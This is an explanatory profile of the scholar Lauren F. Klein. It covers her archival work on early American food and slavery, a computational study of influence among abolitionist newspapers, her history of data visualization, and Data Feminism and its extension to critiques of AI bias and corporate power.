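# Lauren F. Klein: from early American literature to the critique of data and AI

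## Education, university posts and the Digital Humanities Lab

Lauren F. Klein is an American scholar of literature and data at Emory University in Atlanta, where she is a professor of English and of Data & Decision Sciences. She first studied the literature and culture of the early United States. Most readers outside that field know her as the co-author, with Catherine D'Ignazio, of *Data Feminism* (2020), a book about unequal power in work with data. She directs Emory's Digital Humanities Lab and a research network on artificial intelligence in Atlanta. Some of her recent research concerns large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots.

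A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned to predict text. In training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to make the real continuation slightly more probable. After enough training on enough text, the model can write by repeatedly picking a likely next piece and adding it to the passage. Developers call the text used in this first stage the pretraining data. They then train the model further to follow instructions and behave as they want.

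A literary scholar can contribute to the study of pretraining data because, like any collection of documents, it depends on who could write, whose papers were kept and what was later scanned. People who work in old archives have long dealt with such questions, which are hard to answer for Klein's period. Emory News explained in *New English faculty bring expertise in digital humanities* (2019) that the record of the early United States is notoriously incomplete because people at the time thought only certain documents were worth saving.

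Klein works in digital humanities, a field that uses computing to study literature, history and culture, and also studies computing with the methods of those fields. One of its first projects was a concordance to the works of Thomas Aquinas, which the Jesuit scholar Roberto Busa began with IBM's help in 1949. *Where Tradition Meets High-Tech Scholarship* (Gardner, 2025) reports that the project covered roughly 11 million words and took 34 years and an estimated 10 million punch cards. Busa used machines to answer an old scholarly question, where an author uses a given word. Klein told Gardner that the field is concerned both with this kind of work and with how humanistic thinking can help people understand digital technologies and shape their use, which is where her criticism of AI fits.

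### Degrees and posts

Klein graduated from Harvard University in 2000. Biographies disagree about her subject, and some add computer science. The data science department's faculty page at Emory University, *Lauren Klein*, is better evidence because it is the most specific, and it lists a BA in Literature (English and French) without computer science. Her work as a software developer before graduate school is firmer evidence of her computing background.

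She then went to the Graduate Center of the City University of New York (CUNY), where she earned an MPhil in 2006 and a PhD in 2011. Emory lists the doctorate as English, and she submitted her dissertation to the English faculty, though some accounts give the field as English and American Studies. The dissertation, *Matters of Taste* (2011), supervised by the literary historian David S. Reynolds, argued that leading Americans from the late colonial period to the Civil War saw training the palate as part of making democratic citizens. It drew on readings of texts including Benjamin Franklin's autobiography and a novel by Nathaniel Hawthorne.

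Klein still earned some of her income from technology work. The acknowledgments mention five years as an Instructional Technology Fellow at Macaulay Honors College, part of CUNY. According to *GVU Brown Bag* (2012), a Georgia Tech notice for a lunchtime talk, she spent 2007 and 2008 as a consultant to One Laptop per Child, a non-profit that aimed to bring cheap laptops to children in the developing world.

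By the time of that talk, in April 2012, she was an assistant professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), in what became the School of Literature, Media, and Communication. She taught early American literature, food studies, media studies and digital humanities, according to a biography she wrote for MITH, a digital humanities centre at the University of Maryland. When the history blog The Junto interviewed her for *Archiving Abolition* (2013), she was working on a study of eating and aesthetics in the early republic and a cultural history of data visualization. The study became *An Archive of Taste* (2020), and the cultural history, *Data by Design*, was published in October 2026.

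In 2018, a fellowship from the American Council of Learned Societies gave Klein time to write *Data Feminism*, and another from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) and the Mellon Foundation supported her writing of *Data by Design*. Georgia Tech's *Klein Awarded Collaborative Research Fellowship from the American Council of Learned Societies* (2018) traces *Data Feminism* to a design hackathon on campus, where she and D'Ignazio met, and to blog posts the two wrote in 2015. Klein was an assistant professor in March 2018 and an associate professor by December.

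In the fall of 2019, Klein moved to Emory as an associate professor of English, with a joint appointment in the Department of Quantitative Theory and Methods. The department taught data science but required each student to combine the technical courses with a liberal arts discipline, so it needed faculty who could teach both. Klein's first course was on text analysis.

That department opened as an institute in December 2011 and was renamed the Department of Data and Decision Sciences in July 2025, according to Emory University's *What are Data and Decision Sciences?* In The Emory Wheel's *Emory QTM rebrands to Data and Decision Sciences Department* (2025), one professor recalled students who could not explain the old name to parents or employers. The chair, Clifford Carrubba, also linked the change to a job market that AI is transforming. Another professor told the newspaper that the curriculum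 had not changed.

Klein is Professor of Data & Decision Sciences and English at Emory University, according to the English department's *Lauren Klein* page. She also holds a named chair as Winship Distinguished Research Professor. Her older rank of associate professor still appears in places, including the data science department's page, which has "Professor" in the heading and "Associate Professor" in the text below.

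### The labs at Georgia Tech and Emory

Klein founded the first of her two humanities labs at Georgia Tech. A humanities lab is a standing group in which a professor and students work on shared projects, much as in the sciences. Such groups are still somewhat unusual in literary studies, where people mostly write alone.

Inside Higher Ed, a news site about universities, picked Klein as one of five "rising stars" of digital humanities and asked her in 2017 how people do such work at an engineering school. Georgia Tech's *The New Wave in Digital Humanities* (2017) reprints part of the profile. Klein explained that her students tended to arrive with computational questions and that her job was to introduce them to humanistic ones. The undergraduates wanted technical work for their portfolios. They did that work, and Klein also took them to the field's annual international conference, where they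 presented on humanities topics.

Klein directed the development of TOME, a research tool funded by the NEH, with Jacob Eisenstein, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech. Their final report to the agency, *TOME* (Klein and Eisenstein 2015), covers the two years from May 2013. The tool used topic modeling, a method for finding themes that recur across a collection of documents. The program groups words that tend to appear in the same documents, but it does not identify the theme of each group. A scholar who finds *cargo*, *harbour* and *ship* together has to infer that the theme is sea trade, then read the documents to check.

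A later conference abstract, also titled *TOME*, criticizes other teams' topic-model browsers for serving the exploration of the model itself. Klein's group instead wanted scholars with no technical training to use a model to find documents that mattered to their own research, in a collection of nearly 300,000 items from the nineteenth century. Historians would still read and interpret the documents themselves.

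At Emory, Klein directs the Digital Humanities Lab, whose members include undergraduates and doctoral students. Gardner describes two projects there. In one, students used census data to test how well LLMs recognize names that are not traditionally American, and whether a person's gender can be correctly inferred from the name. Odelia Larbi-Amoah, who worked on it, was combining a degree in quantitative sciences with one in women's, gender and sexuality studies. The other project was a study of how political ideas move from the margins to the mainstream, and whether activists, politicians or the press bring them into public discussion. Dani Roytburg, an undergraduate, built his own model of how language changes online for this project. Gardner gives no results for either project.

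Besides experience, students can get authorship credit for this work. Klein started *Data by Design* with a team of Georgia Tech undergraduates and graduate students (Georgia Tech, *Lauren Klein Receives NEH-Mellon Fellowship for Digital Publication*, 2018) and continued it with a new team at Emory, where students built the book's website and the visualizations for its chapters. Four of the Emory students, two recent graduates and two doctoral students, were to appear as co-authors (Emory News, *Digital humanities expert Lauren Klein named 2023–24 Chronos Fellow*, 2023), whereas many humanities books would have thanked them only in the preface.

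### Debates in the Digital Humanities

Klein's other long-running collaboration is an editorial one with Matthew K. Gold of the CUNY Graduate Center, whom she thanked in her dissertation for his support. In January 2015 they started *Debates in the Digital Humanities* as a series with the University of Minnesota Press. Georgia Tech's *Klein to Edit New Series with Minnesota* (2015) lists Gold as series editor and Klein as associate editor, though Emory now describes the two as editing it together. The books appear in print and online, and are meant to publish arguments about the field while people are still having them.

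*The Digital in the Humanities* (Dinsman, 2016) summed up two extremes of opinion about digital humanities. Supporters saw it as a way to shake up literary interpretation, while its harshest critics thought it a fad and a symptom of the bean-counting that was ruining American universities. The series *Debates in the Digital Humanities* makes room for that sort of self-criticism. One volume puts blog posts next to full chapters, including one on race and the field's emerging canon and another on people who do knowledge work in the field outside the usual academic career. In 2017, Klein described her part as helping to "clarify and amplify" what the writers bring. She also worried that as the work grew more specialized, it would create new barriers for newcomers.

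### The Atlanta Interdisciplinary AI Network

In 2023 Klein extended her interdisciplinary work beyond Emory through the Atlanta Interdisciplinary AI (AIAI) Network, which joins Emory with Georgia Tech; Clark Atlanta University, a historically Black university; and the DataedX Group, a data equity consultancy that Brandeis Marshall founded and runs. The Mellon Foundation, a large funder of the humanities, awarded Emory $1.3 million for the network on 9 March 2023, for 36 months (Mellon Foundation, *The Atlanta Interdisciplinary AI (AIAI) Network*, 2023). Klein is the principal investigator, the researcher responsible for the grant. The network opened publicly that October.

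Atlanta is part of the project's rationale as well as its location. When the local news site SaportaReport carried the announcement, Marshall pointed out that 48% of the city's population is Black and that known harms from AI fall on Black people. Rico Chapman, then the lead at Clark Atlanta, cited as a precedent the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who spent 23 years at Atlanta University and in 1900 used data and charts for a comprehensive study of Black life. Klein gave The Emory Wheel present-day examples of harm from AI, such as its heavier use in policing minority neighbourhoods and face recognition that works better on lighter skin.

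In Georgia Tech's *Major Grant Funds New AI Ethics Network That Will Emphasize Atlanta Voices*, Klein explained why humanities scholars should be at the centre of the network even though it includes computer scientists. She said humanities scholars have the expertise in systemic racism, sexism and structural oppression that the people proposing technical fixes for biased AI lack, and should work with technical researchers as "equal partners". Taken literally, this claims too much, because sociologists, lawyers and a fair number of computer scientists study the same problems. But humanities scholars don't have to be the only experts to deserve an equal role, as long as they know something the engineers don't.

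Klein put it better three years later in Emory News' *Mellon Foundation awards Emory $1.8 million to expand ethical AI research* (2026), where she said the special skill of humanities scholars is seeing how culture and power affect a new technology, whether the first books or LLMs. This version is based on what the discipline does, and it also allows for building things. Klein thinks the public is right to distrust the companies now directing AI development, but that people still want to know whether the underlying technology could do some good.

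The network's founders also wanted to turn discussion away from the AI "doomer" narrative, the fear of catastrophe from advanced AI, and toward bias that already exists. The 2023 Georgia Tech announcement lists this among the network's biggest challenges, and justifies the shift on the grounds that the catastrophe is theorized while the bias is already affecting minority communities. Marshall wanted less hype as well as less doom. This is a reasonable way to decide what a humanities grant should fund, but it does not show that the larger risks are unreal, and nobody in the announcement tries to show that.

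The first grant paid for courses, public workshops, a speaker series and research. It also provided more than $150,000 in seed grants for community projects, a little over a tenth of the award. One seed grant paid for an ethnographic study of gaps in training for Atlanta workers displaced by AI automation. Another project, with the Housing Justice League, produced datasets documenting unlawful evictions, which led to a collaboration with the Atlanta Mayor's Housing Lab. The eviction work is the clearest sign of the network reaching city government. Emory News, the grantee's own news service, reports the collaboration but no policy change or prevented evictions.

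The AIAI Data Collective is a plan to collect, document and share training data for AI research, along with the data's context. It is modeled on the Post45 Data Collective, a collection of peer-reviewed literary datasets that Klein's Emory colleague Dan Sinykin co-founded. The Atlanta Interdisciplinary AI Network describes the aim as ethical and contextual data practice, with data released only "when appropriate".

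On 3 September 2026 Emory announced a second Mellon award, of $1.8 million. It adds a full-time project manager and a media strategy intended to bring the Atlanta work into national discussion, and Marshall will lead further projects with city government and community groups. One new effort will build AI systems to help local and regional food distribution organizations share resources and distribute more food with what they have. The award will help make those systems adaptable from one organization to another. Clark Atlanta will also offer a class on data storytelling and critical analysis, and Klein will pilot a class at Emory in which data science students train a historical language model.

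## Early American archives and the history of data visualization

Klein came to questions about data through studying food. Meals leave little evidence behind, and many of the cooks in the early United States were enslaved and had few chances to leave records of their own. Gaps in the historical record that result from who had the power to make and keep records are called archival silences. The historian Michel-Rolph Trouillot wrote about these silences in 1995, and Klein has worked on them since graduate school, first through close reading and later also with computers.

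### *An Archive of Taste*

Klein turned the dissertation on taste and citizenship into *An Archive of Taste* (2020), which opens with the observation that there is no eating in the archive. This is a rule for visitors to rare book rooms and also, as New Books Network's *An Archive of Taste* explains, a problem of method. No food survives among the period's printed records, so Klein has to work from texts that describe growing, cooking and eating, including cookbooks and fiction.

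The argument depends on two eighteenth-century meanings of *taste*: the physical sense and the ability to judge beauty. Because writers used the word for both, training the palate could seem a civic matter. But the founders often displayed their taste at dinners that enslaved people had cooked, and some of them denied that those cooks could have any taste. Thomas Jefferson wrote in *Notes on the State of Virginia* that Black people were "dull, tasteless, and anomalous" in imagination. He had the book printed in Paris in 1785, while James Hemings, whom he enslaved, was there learning to cook for him.

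Klein treats these cooks as people who shaped American culture, and studies them through whatever documents exist. According to the publisher's description on BookCurl's page for *An Archive of Taste*, these range from Jefferson's agreement to free Hemings to Malinda Russell's *Domestic Cookbook*, the first culinary text by an African American author. The two are very different kinds of evidence, because Russell chose what to put in her book while Jefferson set the terms of the agreement. A dinner is decent evidence of a cook's skill and judgment even when the cook wrote nothing about it, but a historian can't learn from it what the cook thought of the guests.

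In an endorsement that Bokus reprints, the literary scholar Rafia Zafar credits *Race and Eating in the Early United States* to "old-fashioned archival work and new-era computational skills". The book does combine the two. In the last chapter, on slavery and silence in the archive of eating, Klein returns to a problem she had approached with software in 2013.

### James Hemings in Jefferson's letters

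That earlier work was "The Image of Absence", an article in the journal *American Literature*. In 1793 Jefferson agreed to free Hemings once Hemings had taught someone else to cook, and he freed him in 1796. Five years later, about to become president, Jefferson wanted Hemings back as a paid chef and asked William Evans, a Baltimore innkeeper, to tell him. Evans reported that Hemings would not go until Jefferson wrote to him personally. Jefferson hired another cook. That November he wrote to Evans again after hearing that Hemings had killed himself, and Evans confirmed it.

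Hemings wrote none of these letters. In them, other people describe a request, a refusal and a death, but they leave out what a biographer would most want to know, such as why a letter in Jefferson's own hand mattered so much to Hemings. One of the few documents Hemings did write is an inventory of kitchen equipment.

A digital edition makes the letters easy to search but doesn't fill this gap. A search for Hemings's name returns only the places where someone wrote it down. Klein instead drew the people in the correspondence as an arc diagram, with names along a line and curves joining those who were connected. The diagram shows Hemings among the people around Jefferson, although it can't show what he said to any of them. A student's post in CUNY Academic Commons' *Visualizing Impossibility* sums up the purpose as making the gaps in an archive visible and treating the limits of knowledge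 as worth thinking about.

The letters don't establish whether Hemings was a proud man who wanted Jefferson, his former enslaver, to treat him as an equal. That story is plausible and may be true, but once a guess is in a biography or a database, later readers can mistake it for part of the record. Filling the gap with a guess would also hide the reason for it, which is that Jefferson's correspondence was kept with great care and Hemings's was not. Marking the gap avoids both problems. The diagram is still limited, because it can only include people whom the letter writers mentioned.

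*The Image of Absence* had readers outside literary studies. In a note for the Center for Ethnography, Mike Fortun called it important to a group that was designing a digital platform for ethnographers and used the article to think about the limits of archives and how to design around them. Klein later worked with Sherman, Morisson and colleagues on *The Power of Absence* (2024), which applies archival theory to bias in algorithms.

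### Tracing influence among abolitionist newspapers

The nineteenth-century newspapers that Klein and Jacob Eisenstein collected for TOME, their topic-modeling tool, are too numerous to read in full, unlike Jefferson's letters about one man. A topic model could show what each paper tended to cover. In a 2020 article, for example, Klein found that *The Christian Recorder*, the paper of the African Methodist Episcopal Church, published mostly religious content. The model could not show which papers changed what was being discussed and which ones followed.

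Soni, Klein and Eisenstein (2021) took up that second question in *Abolitionist Networks* because libraries have preserved papers with white male editors more fully than others, and historians of abolition long relied heavily on those papers. The team used newspapers and magazines published from March 1827 to December 1865, when the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. These came from Accessible Archives, a commercial collection of hand-typed texts with roughly equal numbers of Black-edited and white-edited abolitionist titles. The team added a women's suffrage paper, two general-interest papers and a women's magazine for comparison, and grouped the three papers that Frederick Douglass edited into one source. After they removed articles that shared eight or more consecutive words with another article, about 90,000 remained. They compared ten sources in the final network.

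The method relies on word embeddings, which represent how a text uses each word as a list of numbers, in this case 100. A program adjusts the numbers until words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists. When a word starts to appear among different neighbours, its numbers change, a sign that its meaning may have changed too. For example, *cabinet* refers to a place for storing antiquities early in the collection and to a group of presidential advisers by the Civil War.

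Soni and colleagues divided the years into ten equal periods. They then built each word's embedding from three parts: a base that stays the same throughout, an adjustment for the period, and a further adjustment for the particular newspaper in that period. A penalty kept the adjustments close to zero unless the text gave strong reason for them. This let the team ask whether paper A was already using a word in the way that paper B would use it later:

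**Lead of A over B = (similarity of A's earlier use to B's later use) ÷ (similarity of B's earlier use to B's later use)**

Suppose the top number is 0.6 and the bottom one is 0.3. The score is then 2, meaning that B's later usage looks more like A's earlier usage than like B's own earlier usage. If both papers changed at the same time, for example because of a war, the score stays near 1 and neither is credited with leading the change.

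Some high scores occur by chance, and papers that published early or printed a lot have an advantage. To control for this, the team made 100 scrambled copies of the collection, randomly swapping words between papers while keeping the amount of text in each paper and period the same. For each word, they took the pair of papers with the highest lead score and kept it only if that score beat 95% of the same pair's scores in the scrambled copies. This left 435 cases of one paper leading another. The test is a bit more lenient than the 95% threshold suggests, because the team picked the highest-scoring pair first and then compared it only with its own random scores. The result for any single word is therefore weak evidence, and the totals are more reliable.

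*The Liberator*, the antislavery paper edited by William Lloyd Garrison, led the more moderate *National Anti-Slavery Standard* on 32 words, more than for any other pair. Historians would have expected this, which gives some confidence in the method. The surprising result was that two papers edited by women often led and seldom followed. These were *The Lily*, a suffrage paper founded by Amelia Bloomer, who was white, and the *Provincial Freeman*, an abolitionist paper founded in Canada by Mary Ann Shadd, who was Black. *The Lily* was ahead on *justice* as the word moved from judges and trials toward a broad ideal of liberty and equality, and *The Liberator* was its main follower. The *Freeman* had few readers, yet it led both the widely circulated *Standard* and the Douglass papers. When Shadd left the editorship in 1855, she complained of how little recognition the paper received.

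Papers with Black editors varied in how often they led or followed others. Douglass's papers did both often. *The Colored American* was ahead of *The Liberator* on the words *immediate* and *fight*, which is slight evidence against Garrison's reputation as the most radical voice, but overall both it and *The Christian Recorder* rarely led or followed other papers. Soni and colleagues suggest that these two papers carried on conversations apart from the white-dominated press. If so, a low score reflects this separation and does not measure how much a paper mattered to its own readers.

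The team thinks the results support the historian Manisha Sinha's argument that women were among the leaders of abolition. But *Godey's Lady's Book*, a women's magazine that seldom touched politics, also ranked among the top leaders in the results. Many of the 435 changes involve ordinary words such as *busy*, *bold*, *ears* and *arms*, so a magazine could probably rank highly by adopting a new style of prose early. Two papers might also have copied a third that isn't in the collection. The study does establish that the *Freeman* and *The Lily* were early with usages that better-known papers later shared, which is a good reason for historians to go back and read them.

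### *Data by Design* and the two origins of the chart

MIT Press published *Data by Design*, Klein's history of data visualization, on 20 October 2026. Klein had begun the book about twelve years earlier. Much of its argument is public in drafts on the project's website, which include an introduction that Klein later rewrote for the book.

The Data by Design draft *A Counterhistory of Data Visualization* gives two accounts of where modern charts come from. In the familiar one, about science, Galileo and Robert Boyle taught Europeans to trust observation, Descartes worked out how to turn equations into lines, and others then plotted air pressure, deaths and finally money. In the second, about empire, colonizers needed maps to reach land and claim it, and surveys to find out what was there. Merchants needed ledgers, whose columns let people treat a number separately from whoever wrote it down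 and whatever it counted. A 1770 table from the French slave ship *Marie Séraphique* lists goods for trade and, beside them in nearly the same format, captives who lived and captives who died.

Klein argues that colonialism and slavery helped form the habits of mind behind modern visualization. The book also covers people who used charts to challenge those in power. In 1789, British abolitionists circulated a diagram of a slave ship that showed each captive in its hold. Two centuries earlier, a Mixtec artist had answered a survey by the king of Spain with a map that also recorded the ancestry of the local rulers. *Data by Design* describes the map as testimony to his people's sovereignty and claims to the land.

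Some of these links are solid, since empires did commission maps and surveys, and slave traders did keep tables. The wider claim, that data as such carries the mark of slavery because both turn particular people into interchangeable units, is more of an analogy. Abstraction is much older than the Atlantic slave trade. The draft itself mentions Sumerian tables from 3500 BCE, and several of the early graphs it lists concern soil temperature or barometric pressure. One reader also objected to the first story, arguing in a margin note on Hypothesis, a web annotation tool, that empiricism and data visualization are not necessarily very close. The book is therefore most convincing where Klein looks at one chart and asks who made it and for whom.

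### Playfair's smooth lines

William Playfair, a Scot who had trained as an engineer, published *The Commercial and Political Atlas* in 1786, which contained some of the first line charts of economic data. He had not meant to print the numbers behind them. James Watt, the steam engine inventor and Playfair's former employer, warned him that without tables the charts would seem to rest on his authority alone. Playfair included tables in the first two editions and dropped them from the third, in 1801.

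*Visualization as Argument*, a draft chapter of *Data by Design*, follows a chart of England's trade with North America through these changes. The second edition's table gives a figure for every year from 1770 to 1782 but only one per decade before that. Its chart has extra gridlines for the years with annual data, so a careful reader could tell where there was more evidence. The 1801 version has no such gridlines, and its lines are smoother. Klein's team redrew the charts with modern software and found that Playfair's lines go beyond what the data alone would support. Howard Wainer and Ian Spence, who edited a modern edition of the *Atlas*, had noticed something similar in the chart of trade with the Channel Islands, where the balance of trade reverses seven times although the table records only three reversals.

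Playfair was open about the purpose of his charts. He wrote that they were no more accurate than figures but gave a "more simple and permanent idea" to busy men of high rank. Klein treats this as a serious argument about what charts are for, and thinks later designers, above all Edward Tufte, have mistaken it for a fact about good design. This is persuasive, but the point about slavery needs more care. Playfair mentions the suffering of Africans only in the last paragraph on the West Indies chart, and does not mention slavery at all in the text on North America, even though enslaved labour sustained the trade in both. But the table of imports and exports leaves out the enslaved as completely as the curve does, because the omission began with the decision to count trade in money, before Playfair drew anything.

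### Peabody's difficult grids

Elizabeth Palmer Peabody, an American educator and editor, designed charts that readers have to study rather than take in at a glance. Her *Chronological History of the United States* (1856) shows each century as a ten-by-ten grid, with one box per year. Colour shows which countries were involved in an event, and position within the box shows the kind of event. The conference abstract *The Shape of History* describes how Peabody also sold workbooks of blank charts, so that students could read a chapter and then turn its list of events into coloured shapes themselves.

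In Data by Design's *The Work of Knowledge*, Klein explains that Peabody meant her charts to be abstract, to provoke sustained reflection, and to evoke a different imaginative response in each viewer. Playfair's line shows more clearly when Britain's American trade collapsed, but a student who has to decide where a war belongs in Peabody's grid, and which country's colour to give it, learns that a chart of history depends on its maker's decisions.

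Peabody travelled by rail to promote the method, carrying a roll of fabric samples, and made a large cloth chart for every classroom that bought a set of the textbooks. She called this backbreaking labour, according to *The Feminist Forebears of Affective Design*, a review in Commonplace of a 2016 website on which Klein and four collaborators reimagined the charts. None of the large cloths survive, so like the meals in *An Archive of Taste*, they are known only from written accounts.

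### The website and the twelve years of writing

The companion site to *Data by Design* was the original idea for the book. Its first prototypes opened with a timeline, but empty stretches looked as if nothing had happened, when often the team had just not covered those periods or no record had survived. Klein knew this problem from the archives. In 2021 the designer Tanvi Sharma, then a graduate student, suggested arranging images by year without a line, and Dan Jutan, an undergraduate developer, proposed letting visitors scroll through them. The team finally chose to open with a shuffle of the images, so that no single example always came first.

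The team's new visualizations face the same difficulty with harder material. *What Data Does and Does Not Represent*, by Li, Adams and colleagues, describes the design of a visualization based on a dataset of slaving voyages between 1565 and 1858. The visualization draws attention to the people behind the numbers and to what the data leave out. The team asks people who cite the official site, Data by Design's *Events*, to name all twelve contributors. Emory and the Mellon Foundation paid for a free edition of the book.

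Klein's aims changed over the twelve years. On The PolicyViz Podcast's *Playfair, Power, and the People Behind the Data* (2026), Klein recalled first wanting to add historical and philosophical context to the history of visualization, which had been written mostly by statisticians. *Data Feminism* then reached practitioners, which academic books seldom do, and Klein returned to the project wanting to change how people design charts. Each chapter now ends with advice for viewers and designers. The copy-edited manuscript arrived early in the second Trump administration, when universities were under attack, and Klein revised the opening and epilogue to defend slow humanities research.

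In *First Sentence Friday* (2026), an October interview with the magazine Avidly, Klein said the Playfair and Peabody chapters began in a formal style meant to win tenure, and that the rewritten introduction has the tone the rest of the book should have had. Klein also defended critique, which people outside the humanities often take for mere fault-finding. Klein called it "generative" because scholars examine how the present came about so that people can make better decisions about the future. Designers can judge that claim by trying Klein's advice and seeing whether their charts improve.

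Alberto Cairo, who writes about visualization and read the manuscript, praised the interactive project in the Open Visualization Academy newsletter, though Cairo also sat on its advisory board. In a less friendly note on Hypothesis in June 2024, a reader questioned the draft's content warning for the slave ship diagram, since the audience for a chapter rethinking a famous image had probably already seen it. The book's first sentence, which went through twelve drafts, is "I've always loved charts," but Klein expects some readers to find the history too dark to reconcile with any optimism about charts.

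## Data Feminism and its extension to AI

*Data Feminism* also began with data visualization. In November 2015, Klein was preparing to give a talk in Boston on feminist data visualization, and Catherine D'Ignazio, then at the MIT Media Lab, was planning a blog post on the same subject for a forum on responsible uses of data. Neither knew about the other until a mutual friend introduced them, as they recall in *The Seven Principles of Data Feminism*. Georgia Tech's account of a meeting at a campus hackathon does not mention this introduction.

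Their first joint paper, *Feminist Data Visualization* (2016), dealt with how feminist theory might change both the design process and the finished charts. They later decided that starting with the chart was too late, because by the time a designer picks colours, someone has already chosen what to count, whom to ask and which categories to offer. They therefore widened the subject to data in general. In *Data feminism*, a keynote at a conference in Kansas, Klein (2018) presented the project to digital humanists as a way to ally themselves with activists. The two also posted a draft of the book online, where dozens of people commented and five official reviewers worked in public view. MIT Press published the book in March 2020.

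### Intersectional feminism and the seven principles

Intersectional feminism, a tradition rooted in the work of Black women, treats gender, race, class and other inequalities as interlocking. D'Ignazio and Klein (2020), in *Data Feminism*, explain it through a lawsuit. Emma DeGraffenreid, a Black working mother, sued General Motors for discrimination after failing to get a job at a local factory. The judge dismissed the case because the factory employed both Black people and women. But the Black employees were men in industrial and maintenance jobs, and the women were white secretaries. In the late 1980s the legal theorist Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term *intersectionality* for the combined effect of race and gender discrimination, which the judge had missed.

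The mistake is statistical as well as legal. A factory with a workforce of 100 Black men and 100 white women would pass separate checks for race and gender, because half its workers are Black and half are women, even though it employs no Black women. Anyone who tests a dataset or an algorithm for bias one category at a time can make the same mistake.

D'Ignazio and Klein turn this tradition into seven principles for work with data:

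1. **Examine power:** ask who does the work, who benefits and who gets hurt.
2. **Challenge power:** use data to change unfair arrangements.
3. **Elevate emotion and embodiment:** treat what people know from living through something as knowledge.
4. **Rethink binaries and hierarchies:** question the categories, starting with gender.
5. **Embrace pluralism:** combine several perspectives, giving priority to local, Indigenous and experiential ones.
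6. **Consider context:** find out how the data came about before analysing them.
7. **Make labor visible:** credit everyone who did the work.

The principles of *Data Feminism* are easier to agree with than to apply, and much of the book consists of cases. It opens with Christine Darden, a Black mathematician who joined NASA's Langley Research Center in 1967 as one of its "computers", women who did calculations for the engineers. Men with the same degrees became engineers and rose through the ranks. Darden asked her division chief why, and he replied that nobody had ever complained. She got a better post, but men were still promoted faster. Gloria Champine, who worked in the Equal Opportunity Office, then made a bar chart of gender and rank. The chart shocked the director of Darden's division, and Darden was promoted.

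D'Ignazio and Klein admire the chart but object that Darden's managers would not believe her without it. Their objection is only partly right, because Darden knew what had happened to her, but it took the numbers to show that the same thing was happening to other women with equal credentials.

The book's first chapter, *The Power Chapter*, begins with the life-threatening complications that the tennis player Serena Williams suffered around the birth of her daughter in 2017. Black women in the United States were over three times as likely as white women to die from causes related to pregnancy or childbirth. The country had a national system for tracking hip replacements but none for maternal complications. A health agency could fill this gap if its leaders thought the women mattered enough, whereas nobody can now fill the gaps Klein dealt with in her archival work.

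The chapter on the second principle, challenging power, discusses an early example of redlining, a map by the Detroit Board of Commerce and a federal bank board. The map rated the risk of lending in a neighbourhood by its residents' race and ethnicity, regardless of an applicant's credit record. People can also use maps to challenge power, and in slides for a talk, D'Ignazio (2020) illustrated the principle with a map of femicides in Mexico that María Salguero had maintained since 2015.

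The example for the principle of considering context is a 2014 chart of "daily kidnappings" in Nigeria, which the news site FiveThirtyEight made using GDELT, a database built from media reports. *Principle: Consider Context* explains that the kidnapping of a group of schoolgirls led to thousands of stories around the world, GDELT logged hundreds of kidnappings for that one day, and FiveThirtyEight counted each of them. Any careful statistician could have caught this mistake without feminism, but in the General Motors case you have to know something about how race and gender work together before you think of running the right check.

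### The paradox of exposure

D'Ignazio and Klein warn that collecting more data is not always the answer to problems like the maternal health case. They describe a "paradox of exposure," in which the people who stand to gain most from being counted can also be the ones whom counting puts in most danger.

Their main example is the US census, which the government uses to draw voting districts and distribute billions of dollars. A proposed citizenship question on the 2020 census would have made undocumented immigrants choose between answering, which might expose them to deportation, and staying out of the count, which would make their neighbourhoods lose political representation and money.

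Gender data pose a similar problem. A form with only two gender options leaves out nonbinary people, but adding options can expose them, because they are few enough that someone may be able to identify them even in a large dataset without names. D'Ignazio and Klein praise a Public Health England survey that asked about gender in inclusive terms, but they also accept that making the question optional or dropping it may be better. The makers of FollowBias, a tool that guesses gender from names, used only two categories to avoid exposing anyone.

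Sometimes a better category does not help. Before a traveller steps into an airport body scanner, the operator presses a button for male or female, and the machine compares the traveller's body with a norm for that gender. Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary design professor, has written about how people whose bodies don't match are searched as a result. D'Ignazio and Klein conclude that the scanner should not use gender.

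The word "paradox" slightly overstates what is a trade-off between benefit and risk. But the idea is useful to anyone planning a survey, because it draws attention to who will hold the answers and what else the holder could do with them.

### Corporate capture and economic power

Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) reworked the principles in *Data Feminism for AI*, a paper for the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a main venue for research on the social effects of AI. The first principle changed the most. They write that the 2020 book only touched on corporate interests, and that companies have since achieved a near-total "capture" of AI research and deployment. Corporate capture means that companies control a field's agenda because they own its costly resources. Few people outside those companies have the data and computing power to train the largest models, so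 a handful of firms decide which questions researchers ask and whom the results serve.

*Data Feminism* had put more weight on the privilege hazard, its term for the tendency of people in comfortable positions to miss harm to others. Its example was Joy Buolamwini, a Black graduate student at MIT. A facial-analysis program failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. A dataset that developers used to test many such programs was 78% male and 84% white. The privilege hazard explains why nobody had noticed the problem, but money better explains why a company would keep selling a product after somebody has noticed. A more diverse team at the same company would still have to work on what earns a profit.

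Automated tenant screening shows how power and profit combine. Landlords buy scores that use eviction records, arrest records and credit scores to predict whether an applicant will pay the rent. Klein and D'Ignazio object that these records are of poor quality, because different places publish them in different ways and companies scrape them unevenly. The records also reflect a long history of racial inequality in housing, so the scores harm people of colour most. Unlike redlining, which judged people by their neighbourhood, tenant screening assesses them individually, but it relies on records shaped partly by the same history.

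They also point out that a landlord can learn almost everything about a tenant, who has no comparable means of finding out whether the landlord evicts people unfairly or neglects repairs. Klein and D'Ignazio want developers to build tools for tenants, and the eviction datasets from the Atlanta network are a modest start. The paper doesn't compare scoring tenants with not scoring them. A landlord without a score still has to choose someone, perhaps on a hunch based on the applicant's accent or name, and that could be worse.

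### The feminicide classifier and the limits of participation

Klein and D'Ignazio use D'Ignazio's own project as an example of how to build AI with the people it affects. Working with grassroots activists across the Americas, D'Ignazio helped to design a machine-learning classifier that finds news articles about feminicide, the gender-related killing of women and girls. The classifier was meant to save the activists time, but they refused to automate the whole job. No single definition of feminicide could cover every case, and they saw reading about each woman and recording her death as a way to honour her memory.

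Klein and D'Ignazio report "impressive uptake" among human rights monitoring groups, but give no figures, and contrast this with the many unused AI tools built without consultation. Yet many popular products, including ChatGPT, were developed without this kind of consultation. The point holds better for tools meant for a small group with its own standards, because a developer who misjudges what that group wants has no other customers.

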